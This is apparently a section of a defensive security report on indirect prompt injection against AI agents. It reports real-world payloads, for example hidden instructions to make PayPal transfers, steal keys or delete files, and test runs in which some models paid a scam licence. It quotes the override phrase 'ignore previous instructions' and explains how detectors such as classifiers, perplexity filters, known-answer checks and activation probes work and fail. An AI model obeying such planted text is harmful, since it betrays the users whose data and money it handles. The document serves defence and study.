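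#### The attacks of July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. One team, at Manifold Security, examined Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It did not check that the click came from a person, so any other extension in the same browser could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

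Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because the assistant then reads private records silently. The result for the user is much the same as in EchoLeak, since an outsider uses the assistant's access to those records. Strictly speaking, though, this is not prompt injection, because the attacker injects no text. The missing safeguard is an ordinary check that the click is genuine.

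#### How many demonstrations there are

No one keeps a full count of prompt attacks, but disclosures are frequent. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists disclosures on four consecutive days in August 2025, each about a different AI product. LMG Security (2026) reports that Zenity Labs hijacked five AI browsers in August 2026 using only an email or a calendar invitation. Two of the five vendors replied that there was nothing to fix.

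Other companies pay for such findings. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes the bug bounty programme for Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Meta accepted 64 of more than 630 submissions and paid about $1.2 million. The largest award, $300,000, was for a conventional authentication flaw. Another award, of $90,000, was for an attack similar to agent data injection. A researcher's web page imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now catch the original attack and 100 variations, but it has published no false-positive rate.

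### What scans of the open web have found

In April 2026, Google published the results of the broadest search for attack text. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. They searched for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's subject, and checked the remaining results by hand. They needed all three steps because most pages with such phrases were articles about prompt injection.

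Much of what remained was mild. Some website owners told AI assistants to change their tone or to add useful context to summaries. Others promoted their own business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The researchers found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to damage the reader's computer, for example by deleting all its files. They saw little sign of the advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

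The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive's size also varies from month to month, and Google does not mention correcting for that. The figure supports the claim that interest is growing, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to meet an attack.

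*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorts the prompt attacks it reports by the attacker's goal. The largest group, 28.6%, aimed only to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan. Another 14.2% aimed to destroy data, and 9.5% tried to get forbidden content past an AI moderator. Unit 42 rated the severity of attacks, such as an order to delete a database, by the damage they would do if they succeeded, not by how likely they were to succeed.

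Sewani of Forcepoint, another security company, analysed ten live pages in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One contained complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another directed agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. A third contained a request for a secret API key, the credential one program uses to gain access to another. It also mentioned a "flag", the usual word for the prize in a hacking exercise, so its author may only have been practising. Two more contained requests for a poem about corn and for repeated use of the word "cows". Sewani concludes that a real-world action follows in every case, but gives no evidence that any agent obeyed the instructions.

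Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from mid-2026, also tests what agents do with such pages. Zscaler found two campaigns. In one, fake documentation for a programming library told agents they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error and could pay by card or cryptocurrency. The visible page offered the same worthless licence to human developers. In the other, a copy of the website of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, contained hidden text declaring the copy to be the authoritative site.

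Zscaler then built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a closed environment with no real money. Four of the models, two versions of Llama and two of Gemini, paid for the licence. None of the models accepted the fake DeBank site when they were also given the real site to compare. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake in a test that included other web sources, and a different model accepted it when given the fake site alone.

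The original research identifies no victims of the two campaigns. Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to them. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the scam asked for, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. An auditor who counted database entries would therefore record a loss that the original research does not support.

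Adding up the companies' findings would also mislead, because it would count some sites more than once. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the site with the $5,000 PayPal order, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list one that tells agents to buy running shoes.

### How the harm reaches a business

Leaked records are the harm that researchers have demonstrated most convincingly. EchoLeak is one example, and PromptArmor reported another in the email product Superhuman. When a user asked Superhuman's AI to summarize recent mail, one untrusted message caused it to send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman fixed the problem promptly, but after a real attack a company could not get the information back and would have to work out whose records had leaked.

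The size of a payment loss depends on what the attacker changes. Bankr lost tokens in a single transfer. In the invoice case, the attacker would change the master data, the standing records that later transactions rely on, and so redirect every payment to the supplier until someone noticed. The public evidence for this kind of attack is weaker than for direct transfers, because the invoice email that Barracuda described was only an attempt.

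Screening is an easier target because a favourable verdict looks normal. Unit 42 found a personal website with hidden text telling AI recruiters to label its owner "extremely qualified", and a spa's website with instructions to give only positive reviews. It also found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 separate attempts to make an automated checker approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertising checker in actual use. A successful attack on screening would mainly harm people outside the company, such as better candidates who got no interview or customers who bought the glasses.

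Unwanted purchases can be small. The fake licence cost $3 and the running shoes $45, and another page tried to sign users up for a paid subscription. Such amounts may be too small to need a manager's approval, and they would look like plausible business costs on an expense report. Zscaler's agent bought the licence because it seemed a routine step in the programming task.

An unsafe code change can harm everyone who installs the software, not only the company that accepts the change. The forged safety check that Choi and colleagues used on coding agents could cause this kind of harm. One of the flaws in Willison's August 2025 list let an attacker get the coding agent Amp to alter its own configuration and then run commands. The attacker may also be an AI. LMG Security describes an AI agent that noticed another AI helping to run a project and left it text that people could not see.

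Corrupted decisions are the hardest harm to find afterwards. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested a simple, unprotected email summariser at Forcepoint, with criteria for success fixed in advance. Hidden text in an email altered the summary, and the reader got no sign of tampering, according to ReversingLabs' account of the test. If a manager approved a contract because such a summary left out a warning in the original email, no money would have moved without permission and no record would have changed. The company's systems would show that someone requested a summary, received it and made a decision. Because the summariser was unprotected, the result is not a success rate for commercial products, but it shows why this harm would rarely appear in incident counts.

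### Crude attacks and growing access

Most of the attack text found so far is silly. Google attributes much of it to individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks. One page in Unit 42's collection contains a request for the word "cabbage" five million times. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Sewani sees shared templates on several sites as a sign of organised tools. This evidence does not yet support a company's expecting many skilled attacks through ordinary web pages.

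But the finds look crude partly because of how Google and Forcepoint searched. Both looked for well-known phrases, which an attacker who writes a plausible invoice doesn't need. Google's web archive also leaves out all private email and most social media, where the Grok theft took place. The scans therefore provide the least evidence about the routes used in EchoLeak, the Manus test and the invoice case.

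Crude text can also cause harm when the agent can act on it. Sewani regards a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target. The $3 scam Zscaler described would have earned nothing from an assistant that could only summarise. Google expects attacks to grow because agents have become more valuable targets and automation has made attacks cheaper. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

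In a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo, which TechRadar quotes, 36% of consumers had already given agents access to their email, 29% to their cloud storage and 20% to their financial accounts. These numbers matter more for planning than the share of prompt attacks on the web that are pranks, because the loss from a single successful attack depends on what the agent can do. A company with a payments assistant can list the assistant's permissions today, but it cannot learn from any published figure how often someone will try to abuse them.

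## Why does standard intrusion detection miss them?

The company in the invoice case probably already runs several intrusion detection tools, which monitor networks, computers and web requests for signs of attack. Some compare what they record with known attacks. Others learn what is normal and raise an alert when something is unusual. Neither kind detects the attacker's invoice, because it matches no known attack and the assistant that reads it does only what it does on other days.

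### The invoice's path past six tools

A network intrusion detection system compares traffic with signatures, such as a byte sequence from known malware or the address of a server that criminals use. The invoice arrives by email as a PDF with no malware in it, and its text leaves the company's network inside the encrypted prompt that the assistant sends to the model provider. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how to find agents that employees run without approval, Canale and Soulis (2026) note that a network monitor can identify an encrypted connection to a model provider, often through a delivery network that unrelated services share, but not the program that opened it. Some companies decrypt traffic at the edge of their network and could read the prompt, but they would still need a signature for an attack that is worded like an ordinary business sentence.

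A web application firewall checks requests to a website or web service. Many use OWASP's Core Rule Set, including Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare (*ModSec-AdvLearn*, 2023). Each rule is a pattern of characters with a severity of 2 to 5 points. The firewall adds up the points of all the rules that match and uses the total to decide whether to block the request (*ModSec-Learn*, 2024). This works well against the attacks the rules describe. In a test for *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), the open-source firewall ModSecurity caught 87.9% of 901 SQL injections at its default setting. The invoice came by email, so it never reached the firewall. Even if the attacker had uploaded it through a supplier portal, it would have scored zero because the hidden sentences contain no SQL or script.

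Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on laptops and servers records which programs start, which files they use and where they connect. It might raise an alert when a document editor starts a command shell. In the invoice case, the assistant's program opens a PDF, contacts the model provider and updates the accounting system, as it does for every invoice. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber built to monitor its employees' agents, partly because EDR records that an agent wrote a file but not the prompt or the reasoning that led to it.

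Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing messages and files for confidential material, such as card numbers. The only text that leaves the company here is an invoice sent to a model provider the company has approved. The company loses money rather than data, so the software has nothing to detect.

Behaviour analytics software learns how each account normally behaves and flags departures, such as a login from a new country at 3 a.m. The assistant's account logs in from its usual server during office hours, edits one supplier's record and schedules one payment.

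Finally, many companies collect their logs in a central system for security information and event management (SIEM). *ARuleCon* (2026) describes how these systems use written rules to raise alerts, for example when someone tries many passwords in a row. Rules in Sigma, a format that works with many SIEM products, mostly match single patterns, so they often miss attacks made up of several events, according to *RulePilot* (2025). Rules written for a particular product can connect events, but *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) points out that the default rules for web injection typically depend on an alert from the web application firewall. In the invoice case, no other tool has raised an alert. The logs contain an email delivery, a valid login, a permitted record change and a scheduled payment, all of which succeeded.

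### Six causes, and which of them a company can fix

The attack is in the meaning of the invoice's text, which contains no malicious code. A genuine supplier who had changed banks might write almost the same sentence, so no signature could distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues contrast these context-dependent failures with ordinary software faults, which usually have clear symptoms and known signatures.

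Attackers can also reword a prompt attack endlessly. SQL injections vary too, but every version has to work as SQL, so rule writers have something stable to match. A prompt attack only has to make sense to a model, so David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

When an attack uses legitimate credentials, monitoring program behaviour may not be enough to detect it. Canale and Soulis define behavioural twins as two programs that start the same processes and make the same pattern of connections, but contact different services. On one Windows computer, they ran 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, some of them twins of the agents. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every harmless twin. Their own detector flagged none, because it also checked whether a program was contacting a known AI service. That check solves the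 problem of finding unapproved agents, but it would not help with the invoice, since the assistant is the same program, connected to the same services under the same account, whether it obeys the attacker or the clerk.

Conventional security tools usually have no record of prompts and tool calls. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to SIEM and behaviour analytics having developed when the first evidence of an attack was an event such as a failed login, whereas with an agent the evidence is often already in the incoming prompt. A company can partly fix this by logging the traffic. In *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows*, Ayenson sent an AI assistant's traffic through a proxy that copied prompts and answers into the log system of Elastic, a search and security company, where ordinary log rules could search them. But Ayenson calls the first such rule, a search for a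 few phrases, "very brittle". Part of it matched refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist", which a successful attack would not normally produce.

An attack's effect can appear weeks after its cause. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with a pre-filled prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source. In Microsoft's example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends that company, and the finance chief's firm commits millions to a contract with it. A log rule that connects events within an hour or a day would not connect the click with the contract. Zhang and colleagues describe a more dangerous version, in which an attacker plants a false medical record in an agent's memory and a clinician later receives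 the wrong dose recommendation.

The last cause is that agents give behaviour analytics an unsteady baseline. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that analytics built to model people do not carry over to agents. For instance, an older detection system, working as designed, treats a coding tool that starts many processes at once as abnormal. The specialists advise companies to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning their rules, starting with the riskiest agents, so those agents run without tuned rules for at least that long.

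Even a good baseline may not last. A model can take different steps in response to the same request, and Zhang and colleagues list changes by vendors among the reasons an application's behaviour drifts. If the company sets a wide tolerance to allow for this variation, it will miss attacks, but a narrow tolerance will produce many false alarms, which will outnumber the correct alerts because real attacks are rare.

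A company can therefore reduce two of these causes with ordinary engineering, by recording prompts and tool calls and keeping those records long enough to trace a delayed attack. Adding more signatures won't remove the other causes.

### How often existing tools notice prompt attacks

There are few measurements of how often standard intrusion detection misses prompt attacks. The closest ones concern agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with code, that users install to teach an agent a task. A malicious skill can contain a prompt attack, conventional malware or both, so these tests only partly show how well standard tools detect prompt attacks.

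*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports that VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, missed every skill in the prompt-injection category and 67% of those in the command-injection category. It probably missed the prompt-injection skills because they contained almost no suspicious code. Of the 15 code patterns the researchers counted, four appeared once each in that category and the rest not at all. The exact percentages mean little because the test covered 78 skills in seven categories, an average of 11 per category. The researchers were also comparing VirusTotal with their own detector. Still, a complete miss is unsurprising when the skills contain so little suspicious code.

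Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, found the opposite failure. They tested two general-purpose scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| YARA, with public rule collections | 73 | 49 |
| Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |

False alarms undermine YARA's apparently good result. When either scanner flagged a skill, there was about a 60% chance that it was malicious, but 57% of the skills in the test were malicious anyway, so an alert gave the user almost no information. On average, YARA's rules matched more often in the harmless skills (106 matches) than in the malicious ones (60). Truong-Le and colleagues took most of the harmless skills from public collections and did not check them all independently, so a few may have been malicious, but that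 could not explain a gap of this size.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines 13 public sources, finds that even current scanners built specifically for skills keep false alarms down largely by missing malicious skills.

None of these tests involved a working application. There seems to be no public figure for how often a company's network monitoring, data-loss prevention or SIEM detects a prompt attack on an assistant like the one in the invoice case. The argument that these tools usually miss such attacks is strong, but it rests mainly on how the tools work rather than on measured detection rates.

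Independent testers are only beginning to cover prompt attacks, though they already have established methods for endpoint products. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026), for example, used a 14-step attack and measured how much noise each product generated. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) published a first draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) in June and took comments until 20 July. According to the draft, an attack on an agent often looks harmless at each single step. The draft also excludes traditional endpoint, network and email protection unless the vendor claims that the product protects agents. Tests that follow it would therefore provide little information about the tools most companies already own.

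### What conventional tools can still catch

An injection is often only the first step of an attack. If the later steps resemble an ordinary intrusion, conventional tools have something to work with:

| What the attacker gets the application to do | Trace that a conventional tool could notice |
|---|---|
| Send records to an outside server | A connection to an unfamiliar address, or an unusual amount of outgoing data |
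| Collect records in bulk | One account reading far more records than usual |
| Download and run a program | A new process, a known malicious file or a suspicious command |
| Reach into internal systems | Requests to addresses the application never needs |
| Repeat an attack until it works | A burst of refused or failed tool calls |
| Run up costs or block the service | Very large requests, gateway errors and many tool calls for one prompt |
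| Change one record it is allowed to change | A normal, authorised change |
| Slant a summary or a recommendation | None in the result |

These traces are most useful when the application has a narrow job. Canale and Soulis point out that developers' tools routinely start shells and download packages, so the same behaviour from a coding agent is weak evidence of an attack. A payments assistant should never start a shell, so a standard endpoint rule that detects one may be enough to expose the attack, however the injection is worded.

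Outgoing data is a less dependable sign. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a jump in outbound traffic soon after someone has used privileged access. That suits the theft of a large file, but EchoLeak needed only a short web address containing a few confidential details. Pattern matching works on secrets with a fixed form, which a contract clause or a medical history doesn't have. Uber added a simple filter to its coding agents that searched prompts for passwords and access keys, and Li and colleagues report that 206 of its 212 detections were correct. The filter checks each prompt before it goes out, because Uber's earlier alerts had often come after the credentials had left the company.

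Some prompt attacks become familiar web attacks only after the model processes them. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes how a model that builds database queries or fetches web addresses can convert a plain-language request into SQL injection, or into a request to an internal server that the attacker could not reach directly. The firewall in front of the application receives only the plain language. The web attack appears behind the application, where limits on which addresses the agent may contact can block it and leave a record. In tests of the internal-server attack on seven models, instructions in the prompt to refuse such requests stopped all the direct attacks but did not always stop those that arrived in data returned by a tool, so the paper also recommends limits in the network.

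David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and that a company that responds to failed tool calls may notice an attacker who is still practising. This early warning works best for applications a company has built for itself. An attacker who targets a widely sold assistant can buy a copy and practise on that, leaving only the successful attempt in the victim's logs.

Truong-Le and colleagues provide some evidence that conventional records are more useful when combined with the text. They had an LLM judge skills from their contents alone, and it caught 54 of the 80 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When they added records of what each skill did in an isolated test environment, including its processes, network connections and file changes, the model caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Endpoint software records much the same events, so EDR's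 weakness is less the data it collects than its failure to connect that data to the instructions.

In the invoice case, the most useful conventional rule is to raise an alert whenever anyone changes a supplier's bank details. The rule would fire on this attack however the attacker worded it, but it would also fire on every genuine change, so an employee would need to call the supplier to check each one.

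A biased recommendation produces no equivalent event. The assistant answers a question as usual, and a person makes a decision they are entitled to make. The only trace may be the link that planted the bias. Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant* passes on advice to search email, chat messages and click records for links that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That search can find a planted instruction weeks before anyone acts on it, but only if the instruction arrived in a link and the attacker used one of the expected words. If the assistant read the instruction in the text of a web page, the click records would show only a visit to a web page.

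## How do detectors recognise an attack from its text?

None of the conventional tools in the invoice case examined the meaning of the hidden sentences. Detectors built for prompt attacks try to do that. A typical detector receives a piece of text, such as the invoice, and returns a score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the application blocks the text or raises an alert. Otherwise the text goes on to the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) calls this arrangement a gateway. The detector keeps no memory of earlier requests, so it misses attacks that steer the model gradually over several requests. It also gets nothing back from the model, so it cannot tell whether an attack would have worked.

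### Keyword and character checks

The simplest detectors compare the text with prewritten patterns. One rule might look for "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions", and another for invisible characters or a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. These detectors output the rules that matched, often with a severity for each. The check needs almost no computing power, and an investigator can see from the matched rule why the alert went off.

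Character rules work fairly well because ordinary business text rarely contains invisible characters, although Persian, Hindi and some emoji use them legitimately. The rules would miss the hidden sentences in the invoice, because these are normal letters once the colour is gone.

A worse problem with keyword rules, noted in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), is that they miss paraphrases and attacks in other languages. For this reason, David C warns against deny-lists, which are lists of forbidden phrases. David C also tells buyers to beware of suppliers who claim their product can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer those who understand how their product reduces the risk. Keyword rules are still worth having for copied attacks, which make up much of what researchers have found on the web, but on their own they give little protection against an attacker who writes a new sentence.

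Some products also compare new text with a store of known attacks. They convert the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close that list is to the lists for the stored attacks. This can catch a reworded version of a known attack, but not an attack whose meaning is unlike that of any stored attack.

### Scores for improbable text

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text token by token and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. For a text of N tokens:

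perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. Computing it takes one pass through a language model, which can be a small one.

The method suits one kind of attack, in which the attacker uses software to search for a string of tokens that makes a model obey. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes several such programs. The resulting strings often stand out because they look like nonsense, but a fluent sentence about a change of bank does not. Harmless account numbers, part codes and tables can also score high, because the filter measures whether text is unusual, not whether it is an order.

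Shire and Kim cite tests by Jain and colleagues, who found that none of the input treatments they tried, including perplexity filters, protected reliably against all types of attack. Munirathinam suggests analysing how perplexity changes through a text, which might expose one odd passage in an otherwise normal document, but has not yet built such a detector.

### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of written rules. Developers usually start with a small language model, often from the DeBERTa family, and train it on thousands of texts labelled as attacks or harmless. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to bring its scores closer to the labels. The trained classifier reads a passage and returns one score, which is fast because it doesn't generate text. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's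 PromptGuard 2, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million weights. On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, and the smaller takes 19.

The first PromptGuard was meant to recognise any text that tried to redirect an application. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. Without that context, a classifier cannot distinguish a false notice of new bank details from a genuine one. Meta therefore narrowed PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions and text that imitates the internal markers in a prompt. A polite instruction in an invoice may fall outside that scope. Forged data falls outside it, which would explain why PromptGuard 2 missed the agent data injections of Choi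 and colleagues.

#### How trigger words mislead a classifier

Classifiers can also flag harmless text because it contains a word that is common in attacks. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) gave a popular open-source classifier from the security company ProtectAI a harmless question about whether the user could ignore a warning in some code. The classifier labelled it an injection. Li and Liu found that the classifier had put most of its weight on the word "ignore". That word is common in attacks and rarer in the harmless training examples, so the classifier had learned to treat it as evidence of an attack.

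Li and Liu built a classifier, first called InjecGuard and later PIGuard, and added a step to correct its bias against particular tokens. They trained it once in the usual way, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had another model write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Continuing to train the biased version instead improved it much less.

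The correction may not help much with kinds of text that weren't used to make it. Shire and Kim tried a similar remedy, adding harmless examples that resembled attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test texts built in the same way, but left many on security-related prompts from public collections. A company whose staff discuss security by email could therefore still get frequent false alarms from a corrected classifier.

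### Training on matched pages

A classifier can also use a text's source as a shortcut. If a developer collects attacks from forums and harmless pages from news sites, the classifier can score well by learning to tell forums from news sites. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that a classifier could tell which of 18 collections a text came from 89% of the time, using only a language model's internal activity. Many of these collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so for those, identifying the collection was enough to label the text correctly.

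BrowseSafe-Guard, the detector that Chen and colleagues trained on their web-page benchmark, is designed to remove this shortcut. Each training example is one of the benchmark's pairs: an attacked page, x⁺, and its clean copy, x⁻. The text version of the detector reads a section around the injection and the matching section of the clean copy. It gives each a score f, which can be any number, with higher scores meaning that an attack is more likely. Training reduces this loss:

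L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ × Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty for a score that doesn't match its label. For a page with score f, the penalty is ln(1 + e^(−f)) if the page is attacked, which shrinks as the score rises, and ln(1 + e^f) if it is clean, which shrinks as the score falls. Each penalty depends on only one page's score, so the first half of the loss trains the detector to judge each page separately, as it must in use.

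The second half compares the two pages. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is well below zero and rises steadily once z is positive. The penalty is therefore large unless the attacked page outscores its clean copy by at least a margin m. The weight λ sets how much this comparison counts. For the text detector, Chen and colleagues set m to 0.5 and λ to 0.75.

Page style no longer helps the detector, because both pages in a pair share the same layout, topic and tone. A detector that responded only to these would give both pages the same score. Its lowest possible loss would be 1.42, from scoring both at 0, with 0.69 coming from the first half and 0.73 from the second. A detector that scored the attacked page at 3 and the clean copy at −3 would have a loss of about 0.05. To do that, it has to respond to the injection, which is in one page and missing from the other.

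Both copies in a pair also contain the harmless instructions found on most web pages, such as "click here to continue", so treating these as attacks does not help the detector.

To protect privacy, Chen and colleagues had a model write new prose for the shared parts of each page, but they left the injection unchanged. The detector could therefore still learn a shortcut, relying partly on the difference in style between the injection and the machine-written text around it. Many real pages would lack this clue. Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with general-purpose models given a detection prompt, not with an identical detector trained on unpaired pages, so their results do not show how much of its performance comes from the pairing.

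The text detector divides a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each one and uses the highest score for the whole page. An injection therefore counts equally wherever it appears, and harmless text elsewhere on the page cannot lower the score. But a long harmless page is more likely to cause a false alarm because it has more windows.

### Asking a second model to judge

A company can also ask a general-purpose LLM, without special training, whether the text contains an attack. Chen and colleagues gave the model a written policy with definitions and worked examples, and instructed it to prefer "safe" unless there was clear malicious intent. The model had to return a 0 or a 1 with a short explanation. The explanation is useful to whoever reviews the alert, but it may not reflect what led to the answer.

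A capable judge can recognise an attack by its meaning, even in wording that no rule or training example covers, but it is slower and costs far more than a classifier. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the leading commercial models cost between $19 and $181 per thousand pages, compared with about $0.18 for BrowseSafe-Guard. Li and Liu measured nearly eight seconds per input for GPT-4o and about 15 milliseconds for their own classifier. A user would notice GPT-4o's delay if an agent read many pages.

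Some judges also refuse to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones, so its operator would have to decide whether a refusal counts as an alert. The attacker's text can also manipulate the judge, which lacks a boundary between instructions and data just as the model it protects does. Chennabasappa and colleagues accept this risk for AlignmentCheck, their judge of an agent's actions. They reduce it by withholding raw tool output from the judge and screening what it reads with PromptGuard.

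Chen and colleagues found that recognising an injection and resisting it are different abilities. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page when asked separately whether it contained an attack. This is a good reason to check a page in a separate call before the agent starts work on it, rather than rely on the agent to notice attacks as it works.

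### Giving a model a secret test task

Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness as a measuring instrument. The detector gives a separate model a trivial task with a known answer, followed by the suspicious document, and checks whether the model still does the task. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the task is to repeat a random seven-character key once and ignore the text that follows. If the document is harmless, the key appears in the output. If the document contains an order that the model obeys instead, the key is missing. As a rule:

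document x is contaminated if k ∉ g(s‖x), and clean otherwise

Here k is the key, s is the test instruction that contains it, g is the test model, and ‖ means joining two texts in order. The attacker cannot know the key, because the detector picks it at random. The test model needs no access to the company's records, so hijacking it need not cause any damage.

An ordinary model is not very good at this job. It may resist an injection that would succeed against the application, and then the document passes the test. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the test model to be easier to hijack. Their system, DataSentinel, treats the training as a game between an attacker and a detector:

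min over g of { average of max over c [−ℓ(k, g(s‖c)) − α ℓ(y, f(t‖c))] + β × average of ℓ(k, g(s‖x)) }

The function ℓ is small when a model's output is close to a target. The inner maximum represents a simulated attacker, who looks for a contaminated document c that leaves the key in the test model's output while making the application's model f, given its usual instruction t, produce the attacker's chosen output y. The outer minimum changes the test model so that it stops repeating the key on those documents but still repeats it on clean documents x. The weights α and β balance these aims. Training alternates between the attacker and the test model for a fixed number of rounds. The last term is essential because a model that followed every stray sentence would fail the test on harmless documents too.

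Each check requires a short answer from a full language model. Liu and colleagues mostly used one with seven billion weights, about 80 times as many as the larger PromptGuard 2 model. The answer is yes or no, so an operator has no score to adjust.

The method depends on the attack giving the model a different task. Liu and colleagues found it less effective when the attacker's task was the same as the application's, for example when a spam filter reads a message written to make it answer "not spam". An invoice that openly but falsely states that the supplier has changed banks would probably also pass, because it contains no competing task that would make the test model omit the key.

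### Measuring the model's reaction

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Probes like the one Ye and colleagues used to measure role confusion take these numbers as input instead of the words. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, a detector that uses probes to measure whether reading a document changes what the model is about to do.

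TaskTracker records the activations at the last token twice, once after the model has read only the user's request r, and again after it has read the request and the document d. It subtracts the first list from the second:

Δ = Act(r, d) − Act(r)

The subtraction removes most of what belongs to the user's own request and leaves the change that the document caused. A logistic regression then converts the change into a score between 0 and 1:

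p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·Δ + b)))

To compute w·Δ, the probe multiplies each number in Δ by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts these weights and the constant b so that p is near 1 for documents with an inserted task and near 0 for clean ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on encyclopaedia paragraphs, some with an extra task inserted, such as a trivia question. None of the inserted tasks was malicious, but the probe also recognised jailbreaks and malicious instructions because it had learned to detect any added task, whatever its purpose.

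A detector that reads only the text cannot measure how the model's activations change in response to it. In one experiment, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared paragraphs containing a direct order to answer a question with paragraphs in which the same question was part of the prose. Probes on the model's later layers separated the two almost perfectly. In another experiment, a model had to summarise chat conversations full of other people's requests. Firmer instructions to ignore those requests produced smaller changes in the model's activations, eventually down to the level for clean documents. The measurement therefore seems to reflect which instructions the model treats as its own.

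TaskTracker needs two reading passes but generates no text, so it takes less compute than a judge of the same size. The main obstacle is that a company renting a commercial model over the internet usually receives only its text, not its activations. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running a second, stable model as a stand-in, but a document might affect the stand-in and the working model differently. They also do not know exactly what the activations capture. Like known-answer detection, a probe for added tasks has little to detect in a false statement that contains no instruction.

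### Setting the threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which text counts as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Chen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each form of page, using training pairs they had set aside. For pages converted to simple text, a stricter setting cut the false-positive rate (the share of harmless pages flagged) from 7.4% to 0.9%, but their figures imply that the share of attacks caught also fell, from about 94% to 84%.

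Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed attack would do compared with a false alarm. For one comparison, Chennabasappa and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the point where false alarms reduced the agent's completed work by 3%. An accounts department could similarly base its threshold on how many invoices a day its staff can check by hand.

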